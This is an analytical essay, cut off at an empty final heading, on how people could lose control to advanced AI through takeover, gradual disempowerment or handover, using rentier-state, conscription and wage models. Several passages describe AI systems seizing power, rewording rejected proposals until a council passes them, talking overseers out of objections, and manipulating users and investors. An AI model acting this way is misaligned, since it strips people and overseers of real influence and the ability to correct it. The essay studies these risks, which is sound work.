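# Loss of human control to advanced AI, and whether people would still have a say afterwards

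## What would it mean for humans to lose control, and what would count as still having a say?

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their world. Films have made a violent version familiar, in which machines turn on their makers, but people could also lose control while living comfortably. Some decades from now, AI systems might run a town's hospitals, power supply, courts and nearly all its businesses, and run them well. Every household would have more money than it could easily spend. Once a month, the town would send each adult a questionnaire about taxes, schools and where to put new buildings, and most people would fill it in with some care. The AI system that governs the town would publish the results, but its decisions would be the same whatever people had answered.

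Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to their society. It can happen with or without other harms, so people can be safe and rich but still disempowered.

Most definitions of loss of control concern the machine. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the risk in an international safety report of 2026 as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is. On their account, people are in control when they can set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. The condition about foregone conclusions rules out cases like wanting the sun to rise tomorrow, where people get their wish without controlling the outcome. The townspeople who want clean water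 and have it are in much the same position, because the water would be clean whatever they wanted.

### Three routes to the same town

In a takeover, AI systems seize power against the will of the people who held it. In gradual disempowerment, institutions stop depending on people, and human influence declines step by step without anyone seizing power. In a handover, people deliberately give AI final authority over some or all of society.

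*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could be enough for people to lose control gradually, since institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run. The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks, as in the town with the questionnaires. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to pay for food, land and energy even though the economy looks prosperous by the usual measures.

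Some people believe that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of the species. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls this belief "handoverism". Handovers can also be much smaller. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) includes the case of a company that lets its AI systems decide on research and safety. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes between handing over decisions and handing over trust. People hand over decisions when AI systems make them in practice. They hand over trust once AI systems could take over if they tried, even if people still decide everything that matters. People who have handed over only trust still have influence, but only for as long as the AI systems let them keep it.

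Disempowerment also differs from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a large and healthy population could permanently lose its influence, whereas survivors of a disaster with an enormous death toll could be able to rebuild. Disempowerment may still lead to extinction, since Kulveit and colleagues think that people with little enough influence might become unable to feed and protect themselves. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that people who care whether humanity survives make many of today's important decisions, and that removing them from that role would take away a safeguard. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects an AI to rule everyone permanently, and who calls this "much better than what I actually fear most", which is everyone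 dying.

The abilities of current systems explain why people in the industry talk this way. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. A week earlier, in *AI #195*, Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems able to do all remote work, or to overthrow governments, might or might not arrive within a year.

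### Welfare, authority, influence and stakes

Arguments about a good future with AI tend to conflate four things. Welfare is how well people's lives go. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, such as a vote, an office or a signature. Effective influence is how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. Stakes are what a person could gain or lose through their own choices.

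Welfare, formal authority, influence and stakes can each exist without the others. A prince under lifelong house arrest has only welfare if he has good food, doctors and a library, but holds no office, nobody acts on his opinions, and his guards treat him the same whatever he does. A sick and hungry captive on the throne has only formal authority if his jailers bring him decrees and push his hand across the page when he won't sign. An adviser without office, dying and in pain, has only influence if he persuades a president to sign a treaty that will change nothing until years after his death. A farmer has stakes and very little else if she has no vote, her rulers never consult her, and it is a bad year in which she may eat or go hungry depending on the week she picks for planting.

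This distinction helps clarify what a promise about AI covers. A company that says everyone will share in the wealth from AI is promising welfare, while a government that says a human will always sign off on the decision is promising formal authority. Either could keep its promise in full even as the public lost all its influence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, uses the word "disempowerment" in a narrower sense that can cause confusion. It applies the word to individual users when an exchange with the assistant leaves them seeing the world less accurately, or judging and acting less in line with their own values. Losing a skill is not enough to count. A citizen might not be disempowered in this sense and still live under a government that ignores everyone.

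### A council that approves almost everything

The definition of effective influence concerns what would have happened if people had wanted something else. Political scientists have long treated power in a similar way. Bales cites Robert Dahl, who in 1957 described one person's power over another as the ability to get them to do something they would not otherwise do.

Suppose nine councillors govern a town of 100,000. An AI system drafts every measure and sends them 1,000 proposals a day, so in an eight-hour sitting they have just under 29 seconds for each. Each day they approve 998 and reject two. That evening the AI resubmits those two, reworded but with the same effect, and the councillors approve them. After 250 sittings, the minutes list 500 rejections, but all 250,000 proposals are in force.

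It is tempting to read the council's influence off the approval rate of 99.8%, or off the failure of both rejections. Neither settles it. Suppose instead that the councillors had cared more about quiet streets than about cheap deliveries. Count the proposals whose outcome would then have been different, and divide by the total:

influence = outcomes that would have been different ÷ all outcomes

Suppose the councillors wanted different things. If the AI system still sent the same 1,000 drafts, the councillors would reject 400, and all 400 would come back reworded and pass. The councillors' influence would then be 0 ÷ 1,000, or zero. But if the AI system learns what the councillors care about before it drafts anything, 300 of the proposals would have been different from the start, and the councillors' influence would be 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. The minutes of the actual day are identical in both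 cases, including the two futile rejections. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to see what happens when the council's wishes change. An election that replaced all nine members with their opponents would show this, provided that somebody compared the drafts from before and after.

The simple fraction gives a bus stop the same weight as a power station, which should count for more. Suppose 990 of the proposals are routine and count for 1 point each, and ten are large and count for 100 each, for a total of 1,990. A council that could change 300 routine measures and none of the large ones would score 300 ÷ 1,990, or about 0.15. A council that could change only the ten large ones would score 1,000 ÷ 1,990, or about 0.50. So people can delegate 99% of decisions and keep a good deal of influence, if the 1% they keep are the large ones. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that meaningful agency does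 not require people to supervise every action.

Persuasion makes the test harder to apply. Kokotajlo describes a committee, from the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, that has authority over a group of superintelligences, meaning AI systems that far outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The committee has stopped raising objections because whenever it raised one, the AI patiently explained the mistake, the members came to agree, and the objection had only wasted time. The members may really have been mistaken. A councillor who opposes a bridge because she expects it to collapse, and who gives way when she sees the calculations, still gets the safe crossing she wanted. The test should therefore vary what people ultimately want and leave aside their errors about how to get it. If the AI would also have talked the committee out of wanting a different kind of society, the committee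 had no influence.

Kokotajlo's own test for loss of control is whose mind best predicts what will happen. In his example, a child king trusts his Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind rather than the king's. This works as a warning sign, but it also flags some cases where the king hasn't lost control. A vizier devoted to carrying out the king's wishes would also be the better man to study, since he would know both the wishes and the plans. If the king changed his mind about the war, a devoted vizier would call off the army, while a vizier with his own aims would find a reason to invade anyway.

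### Influence for whom?

Suppose the nine councillors score 0.3. The other 99,991 residents may still score zero if the AI system attends to the councillors but the councillors ignore everyone else. For reasons like this, Chin and colleagues insist that any claim about control should specify who has it and at what level.

Much of the literature discusses whether "humanity" keeps control, which can hide how that control is divided among people. On Bales's definition, humanity loses its influence over civilisation only when no process with humans at its centre shapes events, so the whims of a single human dictator would count as human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure of human agency leaves open how influence is distributed. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is to study what AI might do to the species. But they also mean that humanity could technically keep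 control even if AI systems obeyed five executives and ignored everyone else. Ordinary people, meaning those who do not own, build or command the leading AI systems, would then have no more say than after an AI takeover.

The counterfactual test has to vary the wishes of many people together. One voter's change of mind almost never changes a result, so every large democracy would fail a test that varied only one person's wishes. If most of a country came to want a different tax system and got it within a few years, the public had influence, even though no single vote decided the result.

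### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Much of the worry about takeover comes from the expectation that AI systems will gain enormous power. Bales argues that people need not lose power as a result, because the word has two meanings. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Bales calls this domination when it is illegitimate, and one party's gain in it is another's loss. Power to do things can increase for one party without decreasing for others. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, and by itself it implies nothing about how much power people will have left.

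Bales lists ten further claims to close the gap. Four are about goals: some AI systems will pursue goals, some of those goals will be broad in time and scale, people will lack the control needed to make the goals compatible with human flourishing, and gaining power will help the systems achieve them. The third of these means that alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend, will fall short. Another three claims explain why the systems might succeed in gaining power: they will be more capable than people at the tasks that matter, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power.

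The remaining three describe circumstances, and people most often skip these three when discussing takeover. AI would have to be strong enough to overpower people, yet have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance, since otherwise it would have little reason to control anyone. It would also have to gain more from force than from trade. And it would have to acquire resources in ways that deprive others, such as by taking scarce land. Bales does not claim that disempowerment requires all ten, or that all ten would guarantee it. For example, an AI system with an insatiable need for resources might take people's resources even if the people were neither useful nor dangerous to it.

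What people would lose also varies. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent daily lives, and disenfranchisement, in which they lose influence over the course of civilisation. Suppose humans kept the Earth and ran it as they liked, while AI systems filled the rest of the galaxy. Nobody would go hungry or take orders, but humans would have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

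In 2024, Bales considered the arguments for the strongest of these claims speculative. The claim about capability looks much less speculative after the mathematics of 2026, though a proof about prime numbers is little evidence about whether AI systems will have boundless goals or would gain more by force than by trade. More importantly, the list offers limited comfort because it covers only takeover, and Bales sets the other routes aside. Gradual disempowerment can proceed even with AI systems that have no goals beyond their assigned tasks, and in a handover people give AI the power themselves. People can also lose control without AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts so swamped with fake AI-generated evidence that judges lose control of their cases, though nothing else gains it.

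### When the loss is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as a condition in which people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not meet this definition, nor does temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a separate quantity for each part. *H* is human agency at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given that some hazardous process is under way. They caution that the scale for *H* is not calibrated, and they do not estimate either quantity, but invented values for the council show why a single number would not be enough. In the first year of the arrangement, *H* is 0.1 and *Q* is 0.95, because the town's former engineers and clerks could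 take back the waterworks within a month. Twenty years later, *H* is still 0.1 and the minutes look the same, but *Q* has fallen to 0.2 because the engineers have died and nobody trained successors.

After those twenty years, the council may still have the same legal right to dismiss the AI system that it had at the start. For Sienicki and Sienicki, a nominal right to withdraw a delegation is not enough unless people can reverse the delegation in practice. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests how people might keep the right but lose the practical ability. People who only review an AI system's work gradually lose the skill to produce such work themselves. Their reviews still sound competent, and as long as the system performs well, no crisis exposes the loss.

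To show that a loss of control is permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki ask for evidence of why every realistic way back has closed. Fifty years without recovery would not be enough, because recovery might still be possible later. This standard is a sensible guard against treating each new dependence on AI as a catastrophe. But a society could hardly be sure that it had permanently lost control until long afterwards, so people who wanted to prevent this would have to act on weaker signs, such as a waterworks that nobody in town knows how to run.

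## Why do institutions heed ordinary people now, and how could AI end that?

A town council that needs engineers to run its waterworks has a reason to keep them content, whatever the election rules are. Kulveit and colleagues base their account of gradual disempowerment on reasons like this. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because a business that needs staff has to offer wages somebody will accept, and a government that needs taxpayers has to leave them able to earn. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

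Leverage is whatever people can use or withhold to make the powerful take account of them. Most ordinary people have little to withhold except their work, taxes, military service and attention. If AI systems did the work, fought the wars and generated the profits that governments tax, the powerful would lose much of their reason to care what everyone else wanted.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure and badly for those that aren't, and that machine learning widens the gap. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help him work out which candidate he should want, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. In his scenario, police forces come to hide their failures and suppress complaints because this improves the figures,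 and investors own ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact on the world. People gradually lose control, and there is no moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what people intend, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers succeed.

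### What each system needs people for

People earn money by working, and they influence what the economy produces by spending it. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that pay for work has stayed near 60% of the economy for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and she can pay for it because she did something useful for somebody else. If AI does the useful work instead, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and the economy produces what the owners want unless other people keep an income from another source.

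Firms would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a skilled employee takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes, which mostly don't apply to AI systems. People may also become less useful before AI can replace them, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Deliberate economic influence would weaken too. An industry that decent people refuse to work for has trouble recruiting today, but it could staff itself with AI.

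States need people to pay taxes, run the administration, enforce decisions as soldiers and police, and mostly obey the law without being forced. All of these people can refuse. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its secret police with human beings, and it can't treat the population they come from too badly without risking a coup. Kulveit and colleagues add that the need for educated workers pushed some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped turn them into democracies about two generations later.

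AI could provide much of what institutions now get from people. A government could tax AI companies and use automated surveillance to break up protests before they grew. Politicians might stay in office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. If neither production nor military strength depended on the size of a country's population any longer, its elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for displaced workers.

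Culture, meaning beliefs, values, customs and art, depends on people less obviously, because an idea survives only if people adopt it and pass it on. Many harmful ideas have spread this way, but a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as a weak limit on how destructive a culture could become. That limit would weaken further if AI systems wrote the stories, chose who saw them and made up a growing part of the audience.

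An early example of AI passing on culture came in 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began to show a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for a culture without people, because people found Sydney fascinating and spread it, and the harm was small. It does show that being easy for machines to reproduce can help a cultural pattern survive.

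In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most dangerous of the three systems. People notice when they can't find work, but they may not feel a loss when culture changes what they want. Sahoo worries most about AI companions, tutors and therapists, because people form and revise their values largely by talking to one another. A difficulty with this argument is that people could be equally content whether their values had been captured or their wants had been met. Sahoo proposes an index that would combine the share of popular works made by humans, the share of distribution decisions made by humans, the amount of conversation between humans, and the diversity of what AI produces. Such an index could detect that AI had displaced people, but it couldn't establish that they had come to want things they would have rejected on reflection.

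A culture can flourish without having much influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### Why the systems may fail to protect each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose influence in one system may not be able to make up for it through the others, because the systems affect each other in both directions. If wages collapse, voters could tell the government to share out the profits from AI, but companies could also use their money to influence the government and voters. The tobacco industry did this for decades, shaping both legislation and public attitudes, and AI companies would have more money and better tools of persuasion.

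They also argue that fixing a problem in one part of society can create problems in another. Redistribution would replace people's wages with state payments, giving the government leverage over citizens because they would depend on it for income while it no longer depended on their taxes. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain more power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would also give more control to whoever shaped their opinions.

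This is a good reason to distrust any single remedy, but it does not show that remedies must fail. Every constitution gives one body power over another and then has to restrain the body it empowered. Whether a system of payments would make citizens helpless depends on details such as whether a minister can suspend the payments, and on whether the public secured such safeguards while it still had bargaining power.

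### A strike at 60% and a strike at 5%

Imagine a country that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on sales and company profits, nearly all of which depend on people's work. The government spends everything it raises and keeps a reserve worth eight weeks of revenue. It proposes to abolish elections for city mayors, and half the workforce objects.

If the objectors withhold their taxes, the government loses half of 60%, or 30% of its revenue. Its reserve covers the gap for almost 27 weeks (8 ÷ 0.30). If they stop work, it also loses about half of the other 40%, for a total of 50%, and the reserve lasts 16 weeks. In practice the government would have to negotiate much sooner, because trains and hospitals would stop within days.

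Thirty years later, AI does nearly all the work. Taxes on wages bring in 5% of revenue, and taxes on AI companies bring in most of the rest. The government proposes the same measure, and half of the people who still have jobs object to it.

| Share of revenue from wages | Loss from tax revolt | Reserve lasts | Loss from strike | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 27 weeks | 50% | 16 weeks |
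| 5% | 2.5% | 320 weeks | 5% | 160 weeks |

The strike in the second row assumes that another 5% of revenue, from sales and profits, still depends on human work. A government that can hold out for three years doesn't need to negotiate. It might not have to wait, since it could replace the strikers with AI systems the same day. If most households live on a monthly payment from the state, the strikers would run out of money within weeks if the state stopped paying them.

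The companies have gained the leverage that workers lost. If five AI companies equally split 90% of the country's tax bill, any one of them can withhold 18% of tax revenue, more than three times what the strike costs. The government could nationalise them, but until it does, it has strong reason to heed them.

The example leaves out two things that could help the public. First, revenue is an imperfect measure of leverage. If only 500 technicians knew how to repair the power lines to the data centres, they could have more leverage than a million shop assistants. Second, the country still holds national elections, and if the government respects the results, voters can remove it whatever share of the taxes they pay. But the government could now ignore an election with little risk, whereas before it might have faced a ruinous strike.

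### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if a large part of its government's income comes from foreign payments for something like oil, which takes few of its people to produce. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such governments should be less accountable than others.

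Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross describes several ways oil might have this effect. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, so citizens have less reason to demand a say. They can also buy support through public spending and pay for larger security forces. The tax explanation, which is closest to the argument about AI, was already disputed at the time. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for accountability. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but no pressure for democracy.

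Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made a more general challenge in 2011. They assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences in religion or colonial history couldn't distort the result. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. In 19, democracy rose along with the income, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

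Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger ones. Haber and Menaldo missed this partly because they looked at the oil states without a comparison group, and those states did become more democratic after the 1970s.

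Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments took control of oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of these profits. A wave of nationalisations followed, and by one estimate governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that this caused the change. The estimated effect of oil income on democracy also depends a good deal on the year they date the change to. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person goes with a fall over five years of one point on a 100-point democracy scale if they use 1980, and 4.7 points if they use 1984.

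Oil-producing countries appear to become more democratic after their production declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in production to twenty years after it. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average trend in the sample. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend, and about 13 points above it for countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Rulers who lose oil money apparently have to start listening to their people again, though even after the peak these countries stayed far less democratic than countries without oil. There is no obvious reason why revenue from AI should ever run out, so rulers who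 relied on it might never face this pressure.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Masi and Ricciuti also find that oil's effect on democracy differs between countries. The working paper *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* says that poor data have been a problem throughout the literature, even though the leading theories make the fairly specific claim that governments become less democratic as they rely more on non-tax revenue.

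Norway is the best-known exception. It ranks just above Iran in Ross's list of oil-reliant states, with fuel exports worth about 13% of its economy. But all Norwegian adults could vote from 1913, more than half a century before the country found oil. Norway's case fits other studies that Andersen and Ross cite, which find that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on existing democracies.

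This should somewhat reassure democracies, several of which are likely to be among the first to live on AI. But Norwegians still go to work, pay income tax and staff their own police force, so the Norwegian state never stopped needing them. Even Kuwait needs clerks and soldiers. Oil replaces taxpayers, but the state still needs people for most other things. AI could replace the clerks and soldiers too, so the problem is probably worse than the oil states' experience suggests. A separate doubt about the comparison is that oil did not seem to hold back democracy before nationalisation, when private companies kept the profits. If AI companies keep most of theirs, governments may need taxpayers for longer, and the public would have more to fear from the companies than from a rich and indifferent state.

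### Soldiers and votes

A second historical argument is that states extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers from the general population. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for this view, and some cases fit it. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women over 30, in 1918, after two years of conscription. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for the war in Vietnam.

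Other cases fit poorly with the idea that states extend the vote because they need soldiers. Russia made men of all classes liable to military service in 1874 but had no national parliament until 1906. Prussia relied on conscripts throughout the nineteenth century, but from 1849 to 1918 it weighted men's votes by the taxes they paid. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, although nobody needed them as soldiers.

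Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, who lost their military usefulness because their skill with the sword was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Japan introduced conscription in 1873, and within three years the government had abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the new army defeated them. The peasants who had replaced them waited much longer for their reward, as Japan did not give all adult men the vote until 1925. The men who ended the samurai's privileges were mostly samurai themselves, so a class can't always count on leaders from its own ranks to protect it.

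Being needed is therefore not enough to give people a say. Slaveholders in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved, yet gave them none. Dependence gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need from them, which usually takes organisation and some protection from violence. Kulveit and colleagues make the more limited claim that even the worst regimes of the past needed people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. History supports this claim better than it supports the idea that military service led to the right to vote.

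Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963 and the American draft ended in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone. Rights can outlast the bargain that produced them, because courts, parties and habits come to support them. But both countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so this is only weak evidence of what would happen if a country did not need its people for anything.

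### Would people notice, and would AI warn them?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might see this coming and still fail to coordinate to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't. Christiano expects populist movements for reform but thinks they would generally be poorly directed. He expects intellectual elites to be unsure whether things were going well or badly, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

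In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees" and later wanting to undo it. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them. Noticing the danger therefore helps only if people do so early, while life is improving and what they would lose by holding back is much easier to see than what they would gain. For decades, half of the imaginary country's workforce could have forced almost any concession from the government, but they would have needed to use that power against a danger that had not yet harmed most of them.

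A more hopeful version of the objection relies on AI to notice the drift. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a slow drift would be unstable. If people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, things would soon get far worse than a drift. Christiano partly agreed. He thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, but that if they did not, the drift could be short, perhaps about a year, before AI systems took over outright.

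This exchange concerns AI that fails to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues are instead concerned that each system can do its own job faithfully while society as a whole moves in a direction nobody chose. A company's AI might warn its directors that replacing the last human managers will weaken the public's influence, and the directors could believe it but go ahead because their competitors are doing the same. An honest assistant could likewise tell the strikers that their strike will fail, which is useful to know but gives them nothing to bargain with.

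Still, the objection is reasonable for the early years. If AI followed the intentions of ordinary people, and not only those of companies and governments, it could explain where a policy was leading and help millions of people agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

### Do gradual accounts leave out the people?

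In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader critique of accounts of gradual loss of control, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe while hardly anyone resists, and that every feedback in them makes matters worse. In his view this is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts.

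He lists several processes that could change the course of events, including interpretation. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, much as a solvent bank can fail because its customers expect it to. These beliefs can turn into organised conflict, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry and a movement of people it has displaced. Countries will also differ, as Europe protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Communist Party controls companies more tightly in China. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent and resist a technology that seems to limit their freedom.

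Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's responses to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before that AI exists. Predicting disempowerment might then alarm enough people to prevent it.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict in their original account. They mention protest and revolution mainly to explain how automated security forces could suppress them. But they also discuss redistribution, regulation and stronger democracy as ways to push back, and argue, perhaps wrongly, that each moves the burden elsewhere. It is therefore an overstatement to say that they consider no opposing feedback.

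The critique's historical examples are also less encouraging than they first appear. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts show that people resist, but they did not stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Later labour movements won much more, at a time when factories needed huge numbers of workers. In 2023, Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking against studios that still needed their scripts.

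So the critique makes a smooth decline less likely without making a good outcome much more likely. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest breaks out, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that societies that corrected themselves in the past might not manage it against AI that is cleverer than people. In the imaginary country at 60%, a government facing an uprising would have enough money for 16 weeks, and many of its police would be related to the protesters. Thirty years later, the government could wait for a protest of the same size to end.

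## Would people still earn or own enough to matter?

The strikers in the imaginary country were weak because the example assumed that AI did nearly all the work. Many economists doubt that assumption because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The gains depend on how much of one thing each party gives up to produce another.

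Suppose an hour of computing time can produce either 100 contracts or 20 school lessons, while a teacher can produce one contract or two lessons in an hour. The computers are better at both, but their owner gives up five contracts for each lesson they produce, while the teacher gives up only half a contract for each of hers. The owner therefore does better to use the computers for contracts and buy lessons from the teacher, as long as she sells them for fewer than five contracts each.

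Whether she can live on this depends on the price of a contract. Her two lessons an hour are worth at most ten contracts. If a contract sells for $10, she can earn up to $100 an hour. If computing has become so cheap that a contract sells for one cent, she can earn at most ten cents an hour. Both sides gain from the trade at either price, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that she earns enough to live on. Horses kept a comparative advantage over tractors at some jobs, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, because the work most of them could do was worth less than their feed.

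Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison, that people would be to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some argue that the AI would still trade with people because it would have better uses for its own time. It might, but people would also need to be able to live on what it paid.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn if AI could do every job. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or compute, into any kind of useful work. His model assumes that this knowledge eventually covers every task, including physical ones, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. The amount of any task that gets done is then

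work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)

where α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. For a task that AI cannot yet do, α is infinite.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Unless the amount of it keeps increasing, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and possibly academic economics as examples.

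He then shows that AI would end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries while AI made the goods. The supply of goods would grow a thousandfold but the number of drivers wouldn't, so at some point it would be profitable to move compute into driving, however inefficient AI was at it. People could go on driving alongside the machines. This is consistent with comparative advantage, despite appearances, because the principle doesn't require each side to specialise completely. If one side is big enough, it makes both products and its costs set the prices.

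Those costs then set wages. Nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to replace her with compute, so

wage = value produced by one unit of compute × units needed to replace the worker

Supplementary workers whose jobs AI leaves alone earn less than this, since firms would otherwise automate those jobs too.

In a hypothetical country of ten million workers, one unit of compute can replace any one worker and produces $50,000 of output a year. Compute grows tenfold every decade.

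| Year | Units of compute | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | $1 trillion | $50,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 100 million | $5.5 trillion | $50,000 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 1 billion | $50.5 trillion | $50,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 10 billion | $500.5 trillion | $50,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, falls towards zero even though nobody has taken a pay cut or lost a job. As it falls, workers lose their leverage. Restrepo remarks that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed."

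Restrepo is fairly optimistic about pay itself. In his model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. But he acknowledges that this argument assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If farms also need land and energy, workers in the zone would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But someone who owns no land would receive none of the income from it, and could still end up poorer.

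The transition could also be rough if compute is plentiful and automation is limited by AI's abilities. Firms then automate each task as soon as AI can do it, so workers with the last skill that AI lacks may earn a large premium and then lose it all at once. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages climb throughout.

### If some work stays human

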